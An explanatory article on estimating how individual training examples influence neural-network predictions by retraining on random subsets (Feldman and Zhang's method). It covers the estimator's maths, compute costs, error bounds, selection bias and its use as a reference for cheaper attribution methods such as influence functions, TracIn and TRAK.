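# Estimating the influence of training examples by retraining on random subsets, and its use as a reference for cheaper methods

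## What is influence, and why is it too costly to measure directly?

The influence of a training example is the change in a model's behaviour caused by including that example in the training set. Estimating this influence is called training-data attribution. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, list its uses as valuing and curating data, interpreting model behaviour, and tracing outputs to their sources for copyright questions.

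All of these uses depend on a "what if" question. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked how a model's predictions would change if one training point had been absent. The direct way to find out is to train the model again without that point. Doing this for every point takes far too much computation, so researchers have developed a less demanding form of retraining, on random subsets of the data, and a range of shortcuts that mostly avoid retraining. They now use retraining on subsets as the standard for evaluating the shortcuts.

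### The definition

A training set S is a list of n examples, each an input with a label, such as a photograph and the word "bee". A training algorithm turns S into a model, which assigns a label to any input. For a neural network, the algorithm starts with random values for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. It then adjusts them in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The order of the batches is also random, so the same S can yield a different model each time. The query is the labelled input on which someone wants to explain the model's behaviour.

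Since the model varies from run to run, a comparison "with and without" an example has to be a comparison of probabilities. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the influence of training example i on a query q as

infl(i, q) = Pr[a model trained on S gets q right] − Pr[a model trained on S without i gets q right]

where both probabilities run over the randomness of training. This is leave-one-out influence. It lies between −1 and 1. A value of 0.3 means that including the example raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, and a negative value means that the example does harm. Where the output of interest is a number, such as the loss, the expected output takes the place of the probability.

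If q comes from a test set, the quantity is a train-test influence. q can also be training example i itself, in which case the quantity is the self-influence of i, which Feldman and Zhang also call its memorization score. Self-influence measures how much the model's success on an example depends on having been trained on that example.

Three invented examples show how self-influence varies. In each, a model is right if it agrees with the dataset's label, even when that label is wrong. The first example is an ordinary photograph of a bee on a flower. Models trained without it get it right 98% of the time, because the training set still contains hundreds of similar pictures, and models trained with it get it right 100% of the time, so its self-influence is 0.02. The second is a photograph of a beetle mislabelled "bee". Models trained without it usually call it a beetle, so they match the label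 perhaps 1% of the time. Models trained with it repeat the wrong label 97% of the time, which gives a self-influence of 0.96. The third does show a bee, but from straight ahead and at a distance that makes it look unlike anything else in its class. Models get it right 8% of the time when trained without it and 98% when trained with it, so its self-influence is 0.90.

A self-influence near 1 means that the model cannot predict the example's label from the rest of the data, which can happen even when the label is correct. Feldman and Zhang found that images with estimated scores near 0 included clearly typical members of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. A low score can also arise when the model fails on an example whether or not the example was in its training set, though this is uncommon for standard networks, which typically fit 95–100% of their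 training data.

The odd bee can also affect the model's accuracy on other pictures. Suppose the test set contains another bee seen from straight ahead. If including the training picture raises accuracy on that test picture from 40% to 75%, the train-test influence is 0.35. The mislabelled beetle may well have a negative influence on some test beetles.

### Training noise

Training noise is the variation between models trained on the same data. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the random initial parameters, the order of the batches, and dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) formally defines it as the difference between a single run's output and the expected output for that training set. This difference averages zero over random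 seeds, and averaging R independent runs divides its variance by R.

Random variation between training runs is large compared with the effect of one example. Feldman and Zhang trained the same network 100 times on the full CIFAR-100 dataset (small photographs in 100 classes) and got a test accuracy of 76.06%, give or take 0.28 percentage points. That variation amounts to 28 of the 10,000 test images, even though the training data stayed the same. If a prediction flips after one photograph is deleted and the network is retrained once, the flip is therefore only weak evidence that the photograph influenced the prediction.

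In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) split the error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the expected output, which a better method can close. The other is noise, which no method can predict from the data because the data did not cause it. Attribution in the usual sense therefore describes a training procedure on average, not a particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom also study what they call single-model attribution, where they fix the initialisation and the data order so that only changes to the training data can affect the model.

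An average also hides how much an example's effect varies between training runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two suspect examples. Removing the first raises accuracy by 0.1% every time, while removing the second raises it by 1% but only one time in ten, so their mean effects are identical. Someone who will retrain once should delete the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best should delete the second. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) goes further and treats the trained model as a random variable, which makes it possible to study which examples change the spread of its outputs as well as their average. Influence is still usually defined as the expected change, and the rest of the argument about compute and the use of retraining as a reference depends on that definition.

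### The direct cost

To estimate one of the two probabilities, one trains k models and computes the fraction that get the query right. If the true probability is p, the standard deviation of that fraction is √(p(1−p)/k), which is at most 1/(2√k). Reaching a standard deviation of σ therefore takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, or about 100 for σ = 0.1. A dataset of n = 50,000 examples has 50,000 versions with one example missing, so the total is about five million training runs. Even in the worst case, p = 1/2, 25 runs per version are enough, which reduces the total to 1.25 million. Feldman and Zhang give the number of runs as n/σ² and put it in the millions. If each run took one minute, five million runs would take a single machine nine and a half years.

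Almost all the training runs are for models with an example removed. The models trained on the full set are shared by every comparison, so they add only another hundred runs. Testing more images also adds little computation, since a model trained without example i can be evaluated on all of them. In *LoRIF* (2026), measuring the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a small language model's training data, with 50 random seeds, took 2,550 runs.

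An estimate with σ = 0.1 is not very precise. Feldman and Zhang count a train-test influence as significant if it is at least 0.15. If the error is normally distributed with σ = 0.1, about one in fifteen pairs with no influence would reach that threshold by chance. Reducing σ to 0.01 would take a hundred times as many runs, or 500 million.

Without training noise, measuring the influence of all n examples would take n retrainings, one with each example removed. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, call that prohibitive for large datasets. Training noise multiplies the number of retrainings by 1/σ².

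### Cheaper methods

Four families of methods try to get at influence with one trained model or a handful.

Influence functions use the gradients and the curvature of the loss at the end of training to calculate how the model would shift if one example counted slightly less. (A gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes as the parameters change; curvature is how quickly the gradient itself changes.) In Koh and Liang's version, the change in loss on query q after removing example i is approximately

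(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on one example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The derivation requires that training has reached the exact minimum of the loss and that the loss is strictly convex, that is, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Neural networks satisfy neither condition.

Other methods follow the gradients during training and credit an example with the reductions in the query's loss when the model trains on it. The best known is TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020). At each of a few saved checkpoints, its practical form multiplies the gradient on the training example by the gradient on the query and weights the product by the step size. It then adds up the results. This avoids the matrix H but samples training at only a few points.

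TRAK, by Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), compresses each example's gradient with a random projection and treats the network as a linear model in those compressed gradients. This turns the problem into logistic regression, where statisticians have long had an accurate formula for the effect of leaving out one point. TRAK then averages the resulting scores over a few trained models.

Finally, some scores come from a single training run. Toneva and colleagues introduced a simple one that records whether the model gets an example right at some stage of training and later gets it wrong, which they call forgetting. Panda and colleagues' f-INE is more elaborate. It collects gradient products at each step of one run and measures how easily a statistical test can distinguish the steps that include the example from those that do not.

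### Why these methods need an independent reference

These methods return a number for every training example whether or not their approximations hold, and a user cannot tell from the numbers alone whether they are right. The approximations can fail badly. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that follows gradients during training. Its formula assumes plain gradient descent, but they trained their networks with AdamW, now the standard optimiser. They compared the method's scores with the true effect of each example, which they measured by rerunning training with the example left out of one update. On a small image classifier, the rank correlation between the scores and the true effects (1 for the same ordering, 0 for no relation) was 0.53 at a low learning rate, which is moderately informative, but 0.015 at a rate a hundred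 times higher, which makes the ranking worthless.

People often check influence estimates by looking at the top-ranked examples. Park and colleagues consider this a useful sanity check but subjective and unreliable, because two images can look alike even when one has little effect on the model's output for the other.

Another common test is to plant wrong labels in the data and see whether the method finds them. Pruthi and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small photographs), ranking examples by TracIn's version of self-influence. The first 20% of the list contained more than 80% of the planted errors, compared with less than half for two rival methods. This is good evidence that TracIn finds label errors, but weaker evidence that it measures influence, because any score that picks out unusual examples would do fairly well on this test.

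Indirect benchmarks like these also rank methods differently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a keyword-matching formula from search engines that uses no model, beats gradient-based attribution on some language-model benchmarks and loses to it on others.

Influence scores from methods that need less compute can depend on the order of the training data. Panda and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the positions of two images in the data order. One of the images received a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second. Averaging over runs removes this kind of instability, but not any error that the method makes in every run.

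Retraining avoids most of these difficulties because it runs the actual training algorithm on actual altered data and assumes nothing about convexity, optimisers or gradients. However, it is not a neutral test of every method. Pruthi and colleagues object that deleting one of two near-identical examples is likely to change nothing, even if the pair matters a great deal, and they designed TracIn to explain how the loss fell during training on a fixed dataset. If TracIn matches retraining poorly, it is a poor guide to the effect of removing examples, but it may still explain how the loss fell. Still, most people who want to clean a dataset or delete something from it want to know what removal would do.

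Direct leave-one-out retraining would be the natural reference, but it requires millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang instead train each model on a random subset of the data, so that every run serves as a "with" run for the examples it includes and a "without" run for all the others.

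## How does training on random subsets estimate every influence at once?

Feldman and Zhang's procedure, Algorithm 1, takes as input a training set of n examples, a fraction α and a number of models T.

1. Draw T random subsets of the training set, each with αn examples.
2. Train one model from scratch on each subset.
3. For each model, record which training examples it saw, and whether it gets each training example and each test example right.
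4. For each training example i and query q, compute the share of models that get q right among those that saw i. Subtract the share among those that did not see i.

Step 4 gives the estimated influence of i on q, or the estimated self-influence of i when q is i. For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang chose α = 0.7 and T = 4,000. Each model therefore trained on 35,000 of the 50,000 photographs, and each photograph was in about 2,800 subsets and missing from about 1,200. They also trained 4,000 models on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2,000 on ImageNet, which has over a million larger photographs.

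### A worked example

Suppose there are six training examples and eight models, and each model trains on three of the examples. Example 1 is a photograph of a bee from straight ahead, and the query is a test photograph of another bee from the same angle. The results below are invented. A 1 under an example means the model trained on it, and a 1 in either of the last two columns means the model's prediction was correct.

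| Model | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Ex. 6 | Right on example 1 | Right on the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
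| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Models 1, 3, 5 and 7 were trained on example 1, and all four predict it correctly. Of the four models trained without it, only model 8 predicts it correctly. The estimated self-influence of example 1 is therefore 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The last column gives the estimate of example 1's influence on the query, using the same two groups of models. Three of the four models trained on example 1 get the query right (models 1, 3 and 7), compared with one of the four trained without it (model 4). The estimate is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5.

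Regrouping the rows by whether each model was trained on a different example estimates that example's influence on the query, with no further training. Models 1, 2, 5 and 8 were trained on example 2. One of these four is right on the query, compared with three of the other four, so the estimate for example 2 is 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. The estimates for examples 1 to 6 are 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5.

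Eight models are far too few to give reliable estimates. Example 3 scores as high as example 1, but two of the three right answers behind its score came from models 1 and 7, which were also trained on example 1. Example 3's score may therefore be due to example 1. With thousands of models, such coincidences even out, because the models trained with example 3 and those trained without it will have included example 1 almost equally often.

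Feldman and Zhang point out that networks fit nearly all of their training data, so an example's self-influence is roughly one minus the accuracy on that example of models trained without it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score therefore directly measures generalisation from the rest of the data. This already follows from the definition of self-influence, so the paper's objection is more to the name "memorization" than to the estimator.

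The recorded output can be a loss instead of a right-or-wrong result. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) computes the score as the mean loss of the models trained without the example minus the mean loss of the models trained with it. This order is the reverse of the one used for accuracy, because a lower loss is better. Unlike differences in accuracy, these scores can exceed 1. They averaged 2.41 and reached 80.38 for a set of rare handwritten digits.

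### The quantity that the algorithm estimates

Write m for the subset size αn. The subsample-and-retrain estimator aims at the subsampled influence, which Feldman and Zhang define as

infl_m(i, q) = E_I { Pr[a model trained on I and i gets q right] − Pr[a model trained on I gets q right] }

where I is a random set of m − 1 training examples other than i, and E_I is the average over all such sets. This is leave-one-out influence, averaged over many smaller training sets. At m = n it would be the leave-one-out influence on the full dataset. At smaller m the meaning shifts somewhat, because fewer similar examples are around to make up for the absence of i.

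Applying the definition directly would mean drawing a set I, training one model on I with i added and another on I alone, comparing the two, and repeating with new sets. Each pair of models would measure the influence of only one example, so the number of models would again grow in proportion to n.

Algorithm 1 doesn't need to train models in pairs because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. The models trained with example i and those trained without it can therefore come from different random subsets, as long as each group is a fair sample. Drawing random subsets of size m without regard to i and keeping those that contain i gives a fair sample of the size-m subsets that contain it. The same subsets can then be sorted again for every other example. On CIFAR-100, each model is a "with" model for the 35,000 examples in its subset and a "without" model for the other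 15,000.

This works like a randomised trial that tests many treatments at once. Each training example is a treatment, each model is a patient, and the examples each model is trained on are chosen at random. Because the choice doesn't depend on what the examples contain, the other examples are balanced on average between the models trained with a given example and those trained without it. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, draw on the statistics of such trials for a related measure that averages over subsets of several sizes.

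Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, use the same difference of means to estimate the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory that averages an example's contribution over all subsets of the data. They call the approach maximum sample reuse. They prove that on the order of 1/ε² models, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to estimate every example's value to within ε. Their bound for the paired experiment is n times larger. *One Sample Fits All* (2024) generalizes this into the principle that every sampled subset should update every estimate, and notes that estimators built from with-and-without pairs cannot satisfy it.

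Reuse adds variance that pairing avoids. In a pair, both models share the set I, so its contribution to the output cancels when one output is subtracted from the other. In the reuse scheme, the two groups of models also differ in all their other examples, and that variation cancels only on average. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) warns that the variance can be high for this reason, since a model's output is generally much larger than the change that one example makes to it. For a large dataset, reuse is still much more efficient. The 4,000 models that Feldman and Zhang trained on CIFAR-100 would make 2,000 pairs, enough for a single noisy comparison for 4% of the training set and none for the rest. Even on a dataset of ten points, with a deterministic training algorithm, Wang and Jia found that the error of the reuse estimator fell much faster than that of the paired one.

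Training on random subsets helps much less with groups of examples. Estimating the joint effect of removing a group requires models that saw all of it and models that saw none of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) observe in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that both kinds become geometrically rarer as the group grows. At α = 0.7, about 9% of models miss both members of a pair, which is 360 models out of 4,000. The expected number that miss a whole group is about ten for a group of five and 0.02 for a group of ten, so very likely no model has missed all ten examples.

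### The matrix form

Let A be the table of who saw what, with one row per model and one column per training example, so that A_ki is 1 if model k saw example i and 0 if it did not. Let C be the table of results, with one row per model and one column per query, where C_kq is 1 if model k gets q right. Let r_i be the number of models that saw example i. Then build a table of weights W with the same shape as A:

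W_ki = 1/r_i if model k saw example i, and −1/(T − r_i) if it did not.

The whole set of estimates, one for each pair of a training example and a query, is the matrix product

WᵀC

Its entry for i and q is the average result on q of the models that saw i, minus the average for the models that did not. In the worked example, each model's result has weight 1/4 or −1/4. For the self-influences, C holds the results on the training examples, and only the entries that pair an example with itself are needed.

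For the 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, this product has 500 million entries and takes about two trillion multiplications, which a graphics processor does in seconds. But by Feldman and Zhang's timings, training one CIFAR-100 model took about four hours on one such processor, so training 4,000 of them took around 16,000 processor-hours. When Park and colleagues compare the running times of attribution methods, they count only the training time for this estimator and treat the rest as negligible.

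Published files follow the same layout. *Label Memorization of CIFAR-10N* (2025) is a dataset from 1,500 models trained on CIFAR-10 images with noisy labels. It contains a true-or-false table of which examples each run trained on (A), tables of which training and test images each model classified correctly (C), and the resulting influences. Ecosyste.ms' *Heldout Influence Estimation*, a copy of the documentation for Feldman and Zhang's code, lists similar contents for each run: the indices of the examples in the subset, and right-or-wrong records for the examples used, the examples held out and the test set.

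Because A does not depend on the query, adding a query later means adding a column to C. This requires running each of the T saved models once on the new input, but no further training. The models must be kept, however, and the archive of ImageNet models that Feldman and Zhang released takes up 367 GB. The full table of ImageNet influences exceeds 250 GB, so their download page, *ImageNet Pre-computed Memorization and Influence Value Estimates*, offers only the parts where the training and test images belong to the same class. The page also has their CIFAR-100 scores, which *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) uses to measure memorization.

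### Why the estimates sum to zero

The definition of subsampled influence compares a training set of m examples with one of m − 1. Feldman and Zhang follow it exactly in the proof of their error bound. Half of the models train on subsets of size m and provide the "with" averages, and the other half train on subsets of size m − 1 and provide the "without" averages. They remark that, in practice, models trained on m − 1 examples are essentially identical to models trained on m. Algorithm 1 therefore draws all subsets at size m, which halves the number of models because each one can count towards both kinds of average. Park and colleagues make the same approximation when they relate the difference of means to leave-one-out influence, as do Hammoudeh and Lowd.

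Under this approximation, a model without example i is trained on m other examples instead of m − 1, so another example takes i's place. The estimate therefore compares training with i to training with a random substitute for it.

For a fixed query, the estimates sum to zero over the training set in the limit of many models. When T is large, each example is in close to αT of the subsets. A model that gets the query right therefore adds about 1/(αT) to the estimate of each of the αn examples it was trained on, for a total of n/T. It also subtracts about 1/((1 − α)T) from the estimate of each of the other (1 − α)n examples, which again totals n/T. The two totals cancel for every model. In the worked example, the estimates sum to exactly zero even with eight models, because each example is in exactly four subsets.

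An estimate of zero thus means that an example helps with the query as much as the average training example does. Recovering the subsampled influence requires adding back the benefit of one more average example. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang's models reached a test accuracy of 72.3% with 35,000 examples and about 76% with all 50,000. The extra 15,000 examples therefore raised accuracy by about 2.5 in a million each, and the threshold of 0.15 for a significant influence is 60,000 times larger. Accuracy probably rises a little faster around 35,000 examples than it does on average between 35,000 and 50,000, but even if the benefit were ten times larger, the threshold would still be 6,000 times the benefit. For a single query, the benefit can be larger than the average over the test set. But even if the chance of classifying one picture correctly rose from 0 to 1 over those 15,000 examples,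 the average benefit per example for that picture would be only 0.00007.

The offset does matter when adding up estimates over a large part of the dataset. An offset of 2.5 in a million per example comes to about 12 percentage points of accuracy over all 50,000 examples, while the estimates themselves sum to zero. A sum over half the training set shows whether that half is more useful than the other, but not how much accuracy would fall without it.

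Self-influences can be mostly positive because each one is for a different query. If the odd bee has a self-influence of 0.9, the other 49,999 estimates for that photograph sum to −0.9, averaging about −0.00002 each.

The zero-sum property would disappear if each example were included independently with probability p, as in the random training sets that Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) consider in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*. Including i then doesn't affect which other examples are included, so no other example replaces i when it is absent, and the difference of means is the average effect of adding i. The subsets vary in size, but for 50,000 examples and p = 0.7 the standard deviation is only about 100 examples, so the two designs should give practically the same estimates for single examples. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language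 Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) keeps the size fixed and defines influence as the difference between models trained with and without the example on subsets of equal size. The quantity it computes is therefore the one it defines, and influences sum to zero under that definition.

### Why 70% of the data?

With a larger α, each model is closer to one trained on the full dataset, which is the model people usually want to know about. But fewer models are then trained without a given example. Out of 4,000 models, 1,200 lack a given example at α = 0.7, 400 at α = 0.9 and 40 at α = 0.99. Feldman and Zhang describe 0.7 as a rough balance between the two needs and used it for all three of their datasets.

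A reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper asked why they had not used α = 0.5, which splits the models evenly. If the outputs vary equally in both groups, the variance of an estimate is proportional to 1/(α(1 − α)T), which is smallest at α = 0.5 but changes little near it. For the same variance, α = 0.7 takes 19% more models than α = 0.5, while α = 0.9 takes 2.8 times as many and α = 0.99 about 25 times as many. Training on 70% of the data instead of half therefore requires few extra models, and gives models whose accuracy is within four points of the full-data model's.

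For self-influence, the increase in the number of models needed is larger. Models trained on the example nearly always get it right, so almost all of the noise comes from the models trained without it. These make up 30% of the total at α = 0.7 and 50% at α = 0.5, so α = 0.7 takes about 1.7 times as many models to reach the same precision.

Other studies have used different subset sizes. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models, each on 25% of the documents, so any given document was included for about 100 models and left out for about 300. The study of rare digits used 80% of the data and only 100 models, so each of its scores depends on about 20 models trained without the digit.

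## How many models are needed, and are the large estimates real?

In Lemma 2.1 of their paper, Feldman and Zhang bound the error of the subsample-and-retrain estimator. For every training example and every query, the expected squared error is at most

1/(αT) + 1/((1 − α)T) + ½·e^(−pT/16)

where p is the smaller of α and 1 − α. Error here means distance from the subsampled influence, not from the leave-one-out influence on the full dataset. The number of training examples, n, does not appear in the bound. A million photographs therefore need no more models than fifty thousand for the same precision, although each model takes longer to train.

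### The proof

The proof, in Feldman and Zhang's *Supplemental Material for “What Neural Networks Memorize and Why”*, takes the average with example i from one half of the T models and the average without it from the other half. The errors of the two averages are therefore independent, and their expected squares can be added.

About αT/2 of the T/2 available models were trained on example i. This number varies by chance, so the proof relies on only half of it, αT/4. Each model's answer is either right or wrong, so its variance is at most 1/4, and the average of αT/4 answers has a variance of at most 1/(αT). By the same reasoning, the average for models trained without example i has a variance of at most 1/((1 − α)T).

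The exponential term accounts for the chance that fewer than αT/4 models were trained on the example, or that too few were trained without it. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for counts of random events, shows that this chance is tiny when T is large. At α = 0.7 and T = 2,000, the whole term is below 10⁻¹⁶.

The lemma does not require a separate term for training noise, because the variance limit of 1/4 already covers variation from both the random subset and the random seed. The limit holds only because each answer is either right or wrong. A loss can be arbitrarily large, so the lemma does not apply to scores computed from losses, such as those for the rare handwritten digits.

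### The numbers at α = 0.7

With α = 0.7, the first two terms add up to 4.76/T. The standard deviation of an estimate is then at most 0.049 for T = 2,000 and 0.035 for T = 4,000.

The real figures are at most about half of these, because Algorithm 1 divides all T models between the two averages. With thousands of models, the group sizes stay close to αT and (1 − α)T, so the variance is at most 1/(4αT) + 1/(4(1 − α)T), or 1.19/T.

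| Models (T) | Bound from Lemma 2.1 | Worst case, all models in both averages | Worst case for self-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.110 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| 2,000 | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 4,000 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| 100,000 | 0.0069 | 0.0035 | 0.0029 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 |

The last column assumes that models trained on an example always get it right. Many estimates are less noisy than the table shows, because models get many queries right nearly every time. For a query that 95% of models get right, the standard deviation of the estimate at T = 4,000 is about 0.008.

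About 120 models are enough for a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 1.25 million for direct leave-one-out retraining on CIFAR-100.

Estimating small influences takes far more models, because halving the error requires four times as many. If the true influence is 0.001, reducing the standard deviation of the estimate to the same size takes 1.2 million models in the worst case. At Feldman and Zhang's four hours per CIFAR-100 model, training them would occupy one processor for nearly 550 years. ImageNet models take even longer to train. By their timings, each took about 50 hours on eight processors, so the 2,000 they trained used around 800,000 processor-hours.

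Faster training reduces the processor time needed. For *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) trained 200,000 CIFAR-10 models at 16 seconds each on newer processors. At that speed, 1.2 million models would take about 5,300 processor-hours, a third of what Feldman and Zhang used for 4,000 models. But most influences are far below 0.001. The average CIFAR-100 example adds about 2.5 in a million to test accuracy, and measuring an effect of that size on one query could take about 190 billion models.

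The estimator therefore measures self-influence well, since it is often large, and can find the rare test images whose classification depends heavily on one training image. It cannot rank the hundreds of ordinary bee photographs that each slightly help a model classify another ordinary bee, unless regression on the same models can extract more information from them.

### Thresholds and selection bias

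Feldman and Zhang used their estimates to search for high-influence pairs, each consisting of a training image and a test image from the same class. The training image must have an estimated self-influence of at least 0.25 and an estimated influence on the test image of at least 0.15.

They chose the threshold of 0.25 as a significant level of memorization. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images exceed it. They chose the influence threshold of 0.15 more because of noise. Each of those 18,099 images could form a pair with any of the 100 test images in its class, which makes 1.8 million candidates. If none of these pairs had any influence, and the errors were normal with the worst-case standard deviation for 2,000 models, a threshold of 0.05 would still select about 37,000 pairs, 0.1 would select about 40, and 0.15 would select practically none.

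Pairs with a true influence close to the threshold cause a subtler problem, selection bias. Small influences greatly outnumber large ones, so more pairs lie just below a threshold than just above it. If 2,000 pairs have a true influence of 0.13, 200 have a true influence of 0.17, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02, noise lifts about 320 of the 2,000 above a threshold of 0.15 and pushes about 30 of the 200 below it. About two-thirds of the selected pairs then have a true influence below the threshold, and all of their estimates are too high.

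Feldman and Zhang ran the selection on CIFAR-100 twice, with 2,000 models each time. One run selected 1,095 pairs and the other 1,062. About 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other, which means that about 70% of all the distinct pairs selected were in both lists. They chose a threshold of 0.15 because agreement reached this level there. Agreement was clearly lower at thresholds around 0.1, which they attribute mainly to selection bias.

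The estimates changed little between the two runs, differing by less than 0.015 on average even around 0.1. If the errors are normal, two independent estimates differ on average by 1.13 times their standard deviation, so each estimate had a standard deviation of about 0.013 or less, roughly half the worst case for 2,000 models. With so little noise, most of the pairs that appeared in only one list probably have true influences near the threshold of 0.15. The selection from 4,000 models contained 1,015 pairs, fewer than the selection from either run of 2,000, which fits with noise having lifted some pairs over the threshold. An estimate of 0.16 is therefore borderline, but users of the published estimates can be confident that a pair at 0.3 has a substantial influence.

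Feldman and Zhang found almost no selection bias for self-influence, where there are only 50,000 estimates to select from, compared with millions of pairs. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* also describes the distribution of the CIFAR-100 scores as bimodal, which leaves fewer examples in the middle, where noise could move them across a threshold.

Feldman and Zhang repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with three other architectures and found strong overlap in both the memorized examples and the high-influence pairs. The results differed more between architectures with larger gaps in accuracy.

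### Repeatability in other studies

Later studies have mostly checked self-influence. Zhang and colleagues found that document rankings computed from 192 language models had a correlation of at least 0.992 with rankings computed from all 400. This figure is somewhat inflated because the 192 models are among the 400.

In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used separate groups of models instead. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model on random halves of a small question-answering dataset, divided the copies into equal groups, and computed self-influences from each group. As the groups grew, the rank correlation between them quickly approached 1. They call the variation between groups negligible at 500 models per group, but 1,000 models make only two such groups, so this judgment rests on two values per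 example.

In the largest repeated experiment, Carlini and colleagues measured a score related to self-influence, which was how often a privacy attack could tell whether a CIFAR-10 image had been in a model's training set. The two are related because the attack relies on how differently models behave on an image when they have and have not been trained on it. Scores from two separate sets of 100,000 models had a correlation of 0.9998, and the two lists of the 5,000 most exposed images shared 4,974 images.

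The main evidence that estimates of train-test influence are repeatable is still Feldman and Zhang's pair of runs. Repeating a measurement also cannot reveal an error that every run shares, such as any difference between subsampled and leave-one-out influence.

### The high-influence pairs

Feldman and Zhang applied the same two thresholds to all three of their datasets, although they had tested repeatability only on CIFAR-100.

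| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| High-influence pairs | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images paired with only one training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

MNIST has few pairs because handwritten digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Finding any was still an advance, since Feldman and Zhang mention an earlier, unsuccessful attempt to find individual training digits that affect individual test digits. They take this failure as confirmation that the direct leave-one-out method cannot reach statistical significance with a feasible amount of computation, even on MNIST.

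The images in the selected pairs also tend to look alike. Pairs with influences above 0.4 are almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. More than 80% of the selected influences are below 0.4, and those pairs usually look very similar without coming from the same series. The algorithm uses only records of right and wrong answers and never compares the images, so the resemblance is independent evidence that the influences are real.

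Meeus and colleagues found something similar with 1,000 models trained on random subsets of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. They looked for training images that were influenced nearly as much by another image as by themselves. In the most extreme case, the image's influence on itself was 0.6680 and the other image's influence on it was 0.6681. These two images were near-duplicates, as were the pairs in the next five cases.

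Most affected test images have just one partner, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the selection favours training images that have no substitute. Two similar training images can substitute for each other, which lowers the estimated influence of both on a test image. It also lowers their self-influence, possibly below the 0.25 cutoff. In Meeus and colleagues' language models, records with four near-duplicates in the data had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, even though the models reproduced their text more closely.

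### Removing the influential examples

A stronger test is to delete the training images with large estimated influence and train new models. The 1,015 CIFAR-100 pairs contain 964 different training images, about 2% of the training set. Feldman and Zhang trained networks with and without these images, over 100 runs. Removing them lowered mean test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52% overall, and from 72.14% to 45.38% on the 888 test images in the pairs.

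Accuracy on the 888 test images that the estimates had identified fell by 26.76 percentage points, or about 238 correct answers. The whole test set lost about 254, so nearly all of the loss was on those images.

Selection bias cannot explain this result, because the estimation used none of these models. The smaller training set cannot explain it either. Feldman and Zhang report that removing the 964 images does about as much harm as removing 11,000 random ones. At that rate, removing 964 random images would reduce the number of correct answers on the whole test set by only about 22.

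The size of the loss is also plausible. If the influences added up, 1,015 pairs at the minimum of 0.15 would account for 152 lost answers. The observed loss of 238 corresponds to an average influence of 0.23 per pair, which fits the estimates, most of which lie between 0.15 and 0.4. This supports the estimates as a group but does not verify each pair, since the experiment removed all 964 images at once.

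In another experiment, Feldman and Zhang removed every example whose estimated self-influence was above a given threshold, and compared this with removing the same number of random examples. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images have an estimated self-influence of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for random images. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy and contribute nothing extra.

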